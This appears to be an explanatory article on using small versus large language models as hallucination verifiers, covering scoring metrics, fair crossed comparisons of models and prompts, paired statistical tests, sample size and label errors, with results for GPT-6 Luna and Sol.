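# Does a larger model detect hallucinations better? Model size and prompt choice in automated checking

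## Hallucinations, verifiers and how detection is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains errors. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the model's source does not support it or when it is false. Companies generate far more text than people can check, so they often use a second language model to check it. This second model is the verifier, which papers also call a judge, a detector or an evaluator. The model that wrote the text is the generator.

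A team that has to check many thousands of generated texts can pay for a small or a large model from the same developer to use as its verifier. It has drafted several prompts, the written instructions that tell the verifier what to look for. The team needs to know whether the larger model detects hallucinations better than the smaller one with the same prompt, whether any lead holds when the prompt changes, and whether that lead is worth the extra price. The answers depend on what the team counts as a hallucination and how it scores a verifier.

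### Two kinds of hallucination

Some checks compare a text with a supplied source. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news report in which three alleged attackers die and a generated summary in which four do. A verifier can find the mistake from the report and the summary alone. Other checks have no source and rely on knowledge of the world. In another example from the paper, a user asks for three important inventions of the 20th century, and the response lists the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device". No such device exists, but a verifier cannot learn that from the request, and without a search tool it has only what it retains from training.

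Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, 2025) call a departure from the source a faithfulness hallucination and a false claim about the world a factuality hallucination. A text can have one without the other. Content missing from the source may still be true, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out. A summary can faithfully repeat a mistake in its source. The prompt therefore has to specify which check the team wants. For source checks, Liu and colleagues instruct the verifier to flag unsupported information even if it might be true.

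Gogoulou and colleagues count a paraphrase or translation as a hallucination if the source does not entail it, meaning that the source could be true while the output is false. Given the source "it is cold and wet", both "it is not cold and wet" and "it is cold and windy" are hallucinations. "It is cold" is not, because leaving something out adds no unsupported claim.

Many papers sort hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but not all define these terms the same way. In the older usage, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces to Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. "It is cold and windy" would be extrinsic in this usage, because the source does not mention wind. Gogoulou and colleagues count it as intrinsic, because a reader can detect it from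 the source and the output alone. Liu and colleagues also count texts that contradict themselves and responses that break the user's instructions as hallucinations, which the definition above does not.

### What a verifier receives and returns

A request to a verifier contains the text to check, an instruction and, for a source check, the source. Liu and colleagues also include the question or task that the generator received, when they have it. Their instruction tells the verifier to answer H if the text contains the hallucination and N if it does not. The verifier never receives the human annotators' labels, which serve only to score its answers.

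A verifier may return a label, a score or a probability. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, each model returns a label and probabilities for H and N that add up to one, and the more probable label is the verdict. Most of their verifiers are decision models, a recent type that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text and supplies the probabilities through its interface. GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model from OpenAI, had to write its estimate of the probabilities as text. A probability of 0.9 from one model does not necessarily mean the same as 0.9 from another.

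Gogoulou and colleagues instead gave each model a source sentence and two candidate paraphrases or translations, and asked which one contained a hallucination. Exactly one did, so a wrong choice was both a miss and a false alarm. The two errors therefore could not vary independently, and random guessing would get about half the pairs right. A team that checks texts one at a time has no correct version to compare each text with. Models sometimes answered "both" or gave no usable label, which the researchers counted as invalid.

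The amount of text checked at once also varies. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks verifiers on 11 collections of source checks, pairs one claim at a time with its documents. Checking claim by claim shows where in a response the error lies, but a long response needs many calls. The leaderboard's maintainers calculated that checking a response with GPT-4, a large model of an earlier generation, could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it.

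### Scoring a verifier

Suppose the team has 1,000 texts, and human annotators have found a hallucination in 100 of them. The share of texts that really contain a hallucination, called the prevalence, is 10%. "Positive" means hallucinated. The table gives invented results for two verifiers, A and B, and for two rules that need no language model.

| | Hallucinated texts flagged (of 100) | Sound texts flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
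|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 70 | 90 | 70% | 10% | 44% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Verifier B | 90 | 360 | 90% | 40% | 20% | 75% | 0.33 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 50% | 0 |

The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinated texts that the verifier flags. Verifier A flags 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound texts that the verifier flags, which for verifier A is 90 out of 900, or 10%.

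Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Verifier A raises 160 flags and 70 of them are correct, so its precision is 44%. More than half of the flagged texts are sound, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because sound texts outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound texts correctly passed. Verifier A passes 810 of the 900 sound texts, so its balanced accuracy is (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, an average that stays low if either of the two is low. In counts:

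F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For verifier A this gives 140 / (140 + 90 + 30), or 0.54. The 810 sound texts that it correctly passed do not enter the formula.

Flagging everything yields a perfect detection rate and tells the team nothing. A higher detection rate can therefore come from better judgement or simply from more flags, and only the false-alarm rate shows which. Verifier B catches 20 more hallucinations than A at the price of 270 more false alarms. Real verifiers show the same pattern. On RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts with human annotations against their sources, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna missed 2% of the hallucinated texts, while the dearer GPT-6 Sol missed 6%. Luna also flagged 70% of the sound texts, against 29% for Sol. By detection rate alone the cheap model would win, but its balanced accuracy was 64%, against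 83% for Sol. (Luna ran as a decision model and Sol as a generative one, so size is not the only difference between them.)

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, misleads in the other direction. A verifier that flags nothing is correct on 900 of the 1,000 texts, or 90%, while Verifier A is correct on 880, or 88%.

Precision and F1 also have the weakness of depending on prevalence, the share of texts that contain hallucinations. If 500 of the 1,000 texts contained hallucinations and verifier A kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would rise from 44% to 88% and its F1 from 0.54 to 0.78, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 80%. Prevalence varies this much between real test collections. Among the items that Liu and colleagues used to test for contradictions of known facts, 59% of those from FAVABench contained the error, compared with 10% of those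 from HADTest. A verifier's F1 score on one of these collections is therefore a poor guide to its F1 score on the other.

F1 also depends on which class a paper calls positive. LLM-AggreFact labels a claim "true" when the documents support it. If supported claims are the positive class, verifier A's F1 rises from 0.54 to 0.93, but the rule that flags nothing scores higher, at 0.95. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which doesn't depend on which class is positive but still changes with prevalence. Balanced accuracy is also the same whichever class is positive.

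Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure for choosing a verifier, and their main argument is about estimating how often a fault occurs. Write D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and x for the true prevalence. The share of texts that a verifier flags is then

D × x + F × (1 − x)

Verifier A flags 16% of the texts when 10% are hallucinated, and it would flag 22% if 20% were. The real increase of 10 points shows up as 6 because the verifier multiplies every difference in prevalence by D − F, here 0.6. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy is also the one that best preserves differences in prevalence.

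Their own example shows the limits of that argument. Two verifiers judged 1,000 items, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Verifier A caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of about 15%, and verifier B caught 57% with a rate of about 8%. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. A is better for comparing how often two generators break the rule. But it raises 196 flags to B's 116, and a team that pays someone to read each flagged text might reasonably prefer B. Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight by convention, which may not match how much each error matters to a team. It can also hide opposite errors, so both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate should be reported with it. For example, a verifier with a 90% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would score 80%, nearly the same as A.

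These measures all score fixed verdicts. If a verifier instead returns the probability that a text is hallucinated, the team can choose the cut-off for flagging. A lower cut-off catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A verifier with a high AUROC but a poor balanced accuracy ranks the texts well but has a badly placed cut-off, which the team can move without buying a larger model.

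### What "larger" means

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish this number and often put it in the model's name. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under the same name and generation. Comparisons within a family are the most informative because much else stays constant, which makes a difference between models easier to attribute to size. For this reason, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares models from the Qwen3 family, which share an architecture and range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The size gap is the larger model's score minus the smaller model's score on the same texts with the same prompt.

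Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion at a time, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). It is more than seven times larger than the dense Qwen3-4B by total count, but slightly smaller by active count.

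Most closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, have no published parameter count. Liu and colleagues found none in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced these names, refers to "three model sizes" but distinguishes them by capability and price. The number in the name gives the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers, from most to least expensive, that OpenAI can update separately. By late 2026 the newest versions were GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, so a buyer who takes the latest of each compares different versions as well as different tiers. Price is a poor substitute for size. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol cost five times as much per input token as GPT-5.6 Luna, while in OpenAI's later price list, *Flagship models*, GPT-6.1 Sol costs twenty times as much as GPT-6 Luna.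 People outside OpenAI cannot tell whether the difference in size also grew.

Indirect evidence suggests that more expensive model tiers are larger. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and measured how often they produced the correct next word. On 19 dense open models, accuracy closely tracked parameter count, and Nikolić used this relationship to estimate minimum sizes for closed models. The estimates are at least 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4, 12 billion for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 billion for GPT-5.4 nano. The order matches the product tiers, but the ratios are unreliable because the estimated minimums for mixture-of-experts models of known size ranged from 11% to 86% of the true count.

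The method works because a model's parameter count limits how much text it can memorise. This gives some reason to expect size to matter more when a verifier checks claims against world knowledge, which it must have memorised, than when it checks them against a source included in the request.

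## Setting up a fair test of two models and several prompts

A difference in score between two verifiers can come from their size, their training, their settings, the prompt or luck. The team therefore has to hold everything except size and prompt constant, and test enough texts to rule out luck.

### Choosing the pair

Both models should come from the same family and generation. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, so Meta's later training methods may account for part of the difference they found. Both models should also be instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests, because a base model just continues the text it receives.

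Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. This setting can affect how the same model judges. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked models to rate chatbot answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the five ratings left 71% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained with reasoning on, and 87% to 91% with it off. The team should use the same setting for both models, or test both settings on both models.

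Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can change the model's answers. Very large open models are often quantized. Seo and colleagues, for example, used an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B. Comparing it with an 8B model at full precision would mix the effect of quantization with the effect of size. The team cannot check such details for closed models, but it can record the version and date, and use the same temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and output limit for both models.

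### Collecting and labelling the texts

The test texts should come from the generator and the task that the verifier will face, with easy and hard cases in their natural proportions. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 750 summaries with human labels, instead favours summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed, because the researchers learned little from obvious hallucinations. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62% on FaithBench. The researchers point out that the scores and rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries.

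Answer length matters too. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a human annotator labeled 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 questions. The three best verifiers disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A test on short answers would therefore overstate how well a verifier checks long reports.

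At least two people should label part of the collection independently. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81. Agreement is often worse. Most of the FaithBench annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, yet their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, though it rose considerably after they discussed their differences.

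### Writing the prompts and crossing them with the models

Prompts can differ only in wording, or also in how they define a hallucination, whether they include worked examples, and whether they ask for reasoning before the verdict. A test that only rephrases one instruction probably understates how much the prompt matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used rephrasings written by a language model and treated the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound.

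Valjakka and colleagues varied the definition of a hallucination and the prompt format independently. The strict definition counted any claim that a short reference answer did not support, while the factual definition counted only claims that contradicted the reference or were false. They wrote each definition as a short instruction and as a structured one with rules and a decision tree, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5 mini. The human labels followed the factual definition. With the strict definition, kappa with the human labels was 0.41 for the short prompt and 0.31 for the structured one. With the factual definition, it was 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the definition therefore affected agreement far more than changing the format did.

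This result shows what happens when the prompt defines hallucination differently from the annotators, not that the factual definition is better in general. The choice of definition can also change how verifiers rank. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, includes 14 types of error, four of which concern real works cited with wrong details. The ranking of 20 tool configurations changes depending on whether these four count as hallucinations. The team should settle its definition first, give it to the annotators, and use it in every prompt it seriously considers.

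A fair test should then run every model with every prompt on the same texts, which is called a crossed comparison. The table shows why one prompt is not enough. Its figures are the error counts, converted to the measures used here, that Valjakka and colleagues report for two OpenAI models on all 900 answers.

| Prompt | Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
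| Strict definition | GPT-5 nano | 88% | 34% | 77% |
| Strict definition | GPT-5.4 | 99% | 76% | 61% |
| Factual definition | GPT-5 nano | 78% | 13% | 82% |
| Factual definition | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 15% | 87% |

If the team tested only the strict prompt, it would conclude that the cheaper model leads by 15 points, but if it tested only the factual prompt, it would conclude that the more expensive model leads by 4. Comparing these two models does not isolate the effect of size, because they belong to different generations and OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. Still, only a crossed comparison, which tests both models with every prompt, can reveal that the gap between them changes with the prompt, an effect called an interaction.

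Testing two models with four prompts on 1,000 texts takes 8,000 calls. Messing found that repeating the same call added little precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that new questions were a much better use of the money. The order of the calls also matters, because a developer can change a hosted model during the test. Valjakka and colleagues shuffled the calls for their four format and definition prompts into a single run, which spreads any such change across all the prompts.

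### Counting unusable answers

A verifier sometimes returns an answer that the team's software cannot read as a verdict, and researchers handle this differently. Valjakka and colleagues tried to repair such answers automatically and excluded only those they could not repair. Feuer and colleagues recorded a default verdict of "no preference" and reported the failure rate for each model. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026), which tested prompts for classifying text, dropped an item from the comparison if any prompt had produced an unreadable answer to it.

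Dropping texts with unusable answers for both models keeps the comparison on the same texts but can hide a weakness. Suppose the smaller model gives 50 unusable answers on 1,000 texts and is correct on 800 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 84% without the unusable answers and 80% if they count as errors. If the unusable answers occur mostly on difficult texts, dropping those texts also makes the test easier for both models. The team should count unusable answers separately for each model and prompt, and decide in advance whether a text without a verdict will go to a human reader, like a flagged text, or pass unchecked when the system is in use.

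### Choosing the prompt on separate texts

The prompt with the highest score on a set of texts wins partly by luck, so that score overstates how good the prompt is. Messing gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the random error multiplied by the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of configurations tried. For ten draws, this maximum is about 1.54. If ten prompts are equally good and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. The real inflation is usually smaller, because prompts tested on the same texts share much of their random error.

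Marchenko and Somov compared 36 alternatives with an original prompt for identifying toxic comments, using Google's Gemma 3 12B on 3,584 comments. The best alternative improved balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, but chance alone would have produced a best gain of about 0.8. In the group of comments with the lowest score, where each estimate rests on fewer items, the best gain was 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. Neither gain is evidence that an alternative prompt was better than the original.

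The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labelled texts, the development set, and report its score on another, the test set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this applies even though the model learns nothing from the labels, because choosing a prompt on the same data used to score it biases the score. If the development set is very small, the team might still pick a mediocre prompt, even if the test set then measures its performance accurately. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings changed substantially between runs on small subsets.

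If labelled texts are scarce, the team can split them many times, each time choosing the winner on one part and scoring it on the other, then average the scores. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a version of this for tuned prompts and compared it with reporting the winner's score on the items used to select it. On mathematics and law questions, the winner's score exceeded their reference value by 1 to 3 points on average. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because the reference averages over the shortlisted prompts and the winner may really be better than that average.

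### Why the prompt should not be tuned on one model

Teams often improve a prompt by reading a model's mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them, or by having software do this. If a team does this with only the larger model and then tests both, the prompt has been tuned to the larger model's mistakes. Suppose the tuning adds 6 points to the larger model's score and 2 to the smaller one's. The measured gap between the models then grows by 4 points for a reason unrelated to size. Testing on new texts does not remove this advantage.

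The evidence on how well tuned prompts transfer is mixed. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's score on its initially weakest group. None of the gains held on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly lowered the score on at least one of those models. Results picked for being large normally shrink somewhat when retested, but lucky selection would not turn gains into significant losses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when one model received a prompt tuned for another.

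Tuned prompts transferred better in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026). Of 49 tests of a tuned prompt on a different model, 31 raised the average score on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. But a prompt that helps both models still makes the comparison unfair if it helps one more than the other. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but generally by less. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites work by Voronov and colleagues in which the best prompt templates did not carry over even between models of the same family.

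The team can run a fair test in two ways. It can write a set of prompts without looking at either model's mistakes and give all of them to both, which measures the performance gap between the larger and smaller model when the prompt is the same. Or it can tune a prompt for each model separately, with the same development texts and the same number of attempts, which compares the models as a careful buyer would use them. The two methods can give different answers. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models on eight tasks with a shared prompt and again after tuning for each model. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters rose to first place after tuning. They ran each tuning only once, so chance may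 explain some of the changes in rank.

Using default prompts can also make the test unfair. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Some models' published scores were unusually high compared with their scores across the range of prompts tried, and others were unusually low.

### Comparing the models text by text

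Both models judge the same texts, so the analysis should pair their verdicts on each text. The invented results below are for 460 hallucinated texts and one prompt.

| | Smaller model catches it | Smaller model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model catches it | 345 | 46 |
| Larger model misses it | 23 | 46 |

The larger model detects 391 of the 460, or 85%, and the smaller one 368, or 80%. The size gap in detection rate is 5 points. The 391 texts on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the 69 on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of these. The test statistic is

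(46 − 23)² / (46 + 23) = 7.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the two models were equally good, a value of 7.7 or more would occur about 0.6% of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would raise the standard error of the gap from 1.8 to 2.5 points and waste much of the evidence.

This formula is an approximation that works poorly when there are few disagreements. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for testing models, switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than ten. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the "mid-p" version, which is slightly less cautious than the exact one. The choice of test seldom changes the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four paired tests to seven pairs of models that scored within 2 points of each other, and the tests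 agreed on six pairs. On the seventh, the approximate test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%.

McNemar's test on the hallucinated texts compares detection rates, and the same test on the sound texts compares false-alarm rates. For balanced accuracy, which combines the two, the team can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw hallucinated texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and do the same for the sound texts.
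2. Calculate both models' balanced accuracy on this new sample, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval for the size gap.

To see whether the gap changes between two prompts, the team calculates the gap under each prompt on every new sample and subtracts one from the other. Related texts have to stay together when the samples are drawn. Valjakka and colleagues had three answers to every question, so they drew questions rather than answers when they compared their four prompts. Likewise, a team that checks responses claim by claim should draw whole responses rather than individual claims.

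Testing more prompts raises the chance of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. Marchenko and Somov use Holm's correction, which for four tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 5%/4, the next below 5%/3 and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

### How many texts the test needs

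Write g for the size gap in detection rate and d for the share of hallucinated texts on which the models disagree. Score each text +1 if only the larger model catches the hallucination, −1 if only the smaller one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is g and their variance is d − g², so with n texts the standard error of the gap is the square root of (d − g²)/n. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a real gap at the 5% level, the gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives

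n = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

For a gap of 5 points and disagreement on 15% of the texts, this comes to about 460. The table gives rounded values for other cases.

| Size gap | Models disagree on 10% | On 15% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 1,730 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 620 |
| 10 points | 70 | 110 | 150 |

All 460 texts must be hallucinated. If 10% of texts are, the team would have to label about 4,600 at random to find that many. A pilot can give the team only a rough estimate of d, the share of hallucinated texts on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 15 of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

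A change in the gap between two models is harder to detect than the gap itself, because the errors of two estimates add up. Detecting a 5-point change from one prompt to another takes about 925 hallucinated texts per prompt if the two gaps are estimated independently and the models disagree on 15% of the texts with each prompt. A crossed comparison uses the same texts for both prompts, and fewer texts may be enough if those that only the larger model gets right tend to be the same with either prompt. A test with 100 or 200 hallucinated texts can therefore detect a large change in the gap, like the one between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4, but failing to find a small change is weak evidence that there is none.

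### Errors in the human labels

Adding more texts doesn't correct for wrong labels. Label errors that are unrelated to the models' verdicts shrink the measured gap between the models. If a share e of the texts labelled hallucinated are really sound, and a share s of those labelled sound are really hallucinated, the measured gap in balanced accuracy is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e − s. With 10% errors in each class, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.

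Other labelling errors distort the measured gap between the models. If annotators miss subtle hallucinations that only the larger model catches, those correct detections count as false alarms. If annotators see a model's verdict before they decide, their labels may be biased towards that verdict.

Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 claims from 14 collections of source checks. Four large language models judged every claim, and three automated reviews of their reasoning reduced the cases that conflicted with the original labels to 344. Human annotators examined these and found that 117 claims had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0 to 67.2 and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 66.9 to 78.1. The gap between them grew from 7.9 to 10.9 points. On the ambiguous claims alone, scored by their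 original labels, the smaller model scored 13.5 and the larger model 8.2.

The growth is consistent with label errors hiding part of a larger model's lead, but the correction method may exaggerate that growth. The annotators only reconsidered labels that at least one of four strong models had disputed, so every correction moved a label towards a strong model's verdict. Llama 3.3 70B probably resembles those models more than the 8B model does. The same selection explains why scores on the ambiguous claims are so low.

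The errors were also uneven across the two labels. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. *RePOPE* (2025), a re-annotation of a test that asks whether an object appears in an image, likewise found more errors among images labelled as containing the object than among those labelled as not containing it. Correcting the errors changed the ranking of models by F1.

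A team with a limited budget should first recheck the texts on which its two models disagree. A wrong label on any other text affects both models alike and doesn't change the result of McNemar's test. The annotators should not see which model gave which verdict, and they should recheck all the disagreements, including those where the original label favours the larger model. Seo and colleagues' annotators needed four minutes per claim on average. At that rate, each annotator would need less than five hours for the 69 disagreements in the example. The team can put texts that remain ambiguous in a separate group and calculate the size gap with and without them.

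## Results when only the model's size changes

Published comparisons of a small and a large verifier seldom meet all these conditions. The two models often differ in version, training or answer format as well as size, so each measured gap has to be checked for these other differences.

### GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol on five kinds of error

In their October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol on the same 9,852 items. The items come from six existing collections, and each one tests for a single kind of error:

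- A factual contradiction is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong date. The texts come from FAVABench, a set of annotated answers by ChatGPT and Llama models, and from HADTest, where GPT-4o inserted one error into each faulty answer.
- A factual fabrication is an invented or unverifiable detail, or an exaggeration presented as fact. The texts come from the same two collections.
- A context inconsistency is a claim that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. RAGTruth provides the texts, which six language models wrote.
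- A logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the text itself. ContraDoc consists of news, Wikipedia and story documents, half of them with an added contradiction, and ROSCOE of step-by-step reasoning.
- An instruction inconsistency is a response that breaks an explicit instruction, such as a word limit. IF-RewardBench has responses from 16 models.

A team that checks only for false or unsupported claims should give less weight to the results on self-contradictions and broken instructions.

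For each kind of error, both models received the same prompt, which told them to ignore every other kind. The criteria distinguish between similar errors. For example, an invented study counts as a fabrication, but a wrong date counts as a contradiction. Liu and colleagues wrote only one prompt for each kind of error, so they could not tell whether another wording would have changed the gaps between the models.

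The table gives the balanced accuracy of both models on each collection.

| Kind of error | Collection | Texts (with the error) | Luna | Sol | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | FAVABench | 377 (224) | 65.6% | 67.3% | +1.7 |
| Factual contradiction | HADTest | 1,244 (120) | 73.0% | 80.4% | +7.4 |
| Factual fabrication | FAVABench | 351 (198) | 68.5% | 68.4% | −0.1 |
| Factual fabrication | HADTest | 1,265 (141) | 86.3% | 92.6% | +6.3 |
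| Context inconsistency | RAGTruth | 2,675 (943) | 64.0% | 82.7% | +18.7 |
| Logical inconsistency | ContraDoc | 891 (449) | 68.2% | 77.7% | +9.5 |
| Logical inconsistency | ROSCOE | 755 (89) | 61.1% | 65.2% | +4.1 |
| Instruction inconsistency | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 (1,600) | 54.2% | 78.9% | +24.7 |

Sol leads Luna in seven of the eight rows and ties in the other. Chance could explain some of the smaller leads, such as 1.7 points for contradictions in FAVABench and 4.1 points on ROSCOE. The standard errors of those two gaps would be about 3 and 4 points if the models made their errors independently, and are probably a little smaller because both models judged the same texts. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger leads on HADTest, RAGTruth, ContraDoc and IF-RewardBench.

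Liu and colleagues also pooled the collections for each kind of error, which changes the result for fabrication. Luna scores 82.7% and Sol 82.1%, so the cheaper model appears slightly ahead, although it leads by no more than a tenth of a point in either collection. This happens because FAVABench supplies 58% of the texts with fabrications but only 12% of the sound ones. Luna flags freely on FAVABench, and the extra fabrications it catches there count almost fully toward the pooled score, while its many false alarms there barely count. If both collections had equal weight, Sol would lead by about 3 points. For factual contradictions, the pooled scores are 77.8% for Luna and 81.6% for Sol, and for logical inconsistencies they are 67.0% and 77.1%.

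The two largest gaps between Sol and Luna arose because Luna did badly, not because Sol did unusually well. On IF-RewardBench, Luna wrongly flagged 89% of the responses that obeyed every instruction, so it scored only 4 points above guessing. On RAGTruth, Luna wrongly flagged 70% of the sound texts, while two other cheap verifiers in the study scored within 0.2 points of Sol.

Sol's lead over Luna on RAGTruth also varied with the task. It was 16 points on answers to questions and on summaries, and 28 on texts that describe structured data, where Luna scored 51%. The lead changed little with the model that wrote the text, from 14 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 16 for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. On IF-RewardBench, Sol led by 21 points for single requests and for longer conversations, and by 33 when the instructions were in a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model.

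Some tasks were too hard for either model. On ROSCOE's arithmetic solutions, Luna scored 76% and Sol 84%, but on two of ROSCOE's three other sources of reasoning, both models scored between 48% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small gap between the models on such a task does not mean that the smaller one is good enough.

Sol's lead was almost 19 points on RAGTruth, where the request included the source, but at most 7 points on the two kinds of factual error, for which neither model had a source to consult. These results do not fit the idea that size matters most when a verifier has to rely on memorised facts. But the RAGTruth gap depends heavily on the cut-off of 50%, at which Luna flagged about 80% of the texts. Luna's verdicts on RAGTruth were wrong more often than right at every confidence level between 55% and 95%, so a stricter cut-off would probably have raised its plain accuracy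 and might have raised its balanced accuracy too. However, the maintainers of LLM-AggreFact report that choosing a separate cut-off for each collection brought slight gains in earlier work, and little for the strongest language models of the time.

### What separates Luna from Sol besides size

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Sol as the mid-priced model and Luna as the lower tier, both less capable than the flagship GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the two with methods similar to Astra's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. OpenAI's documentation for the previous version, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, likens Luna to the nano tier of the earlier GPT-5 models. These sources suggest that Sol is larger than Luna but don't indicate by how much.

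The two models also answered in different ways. Luna gave its verdicts as a decision model, through OpenAI's Decisions API. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the company built this service with Luna, and the service can respond up to ten times faster than Luna does through the general interface.

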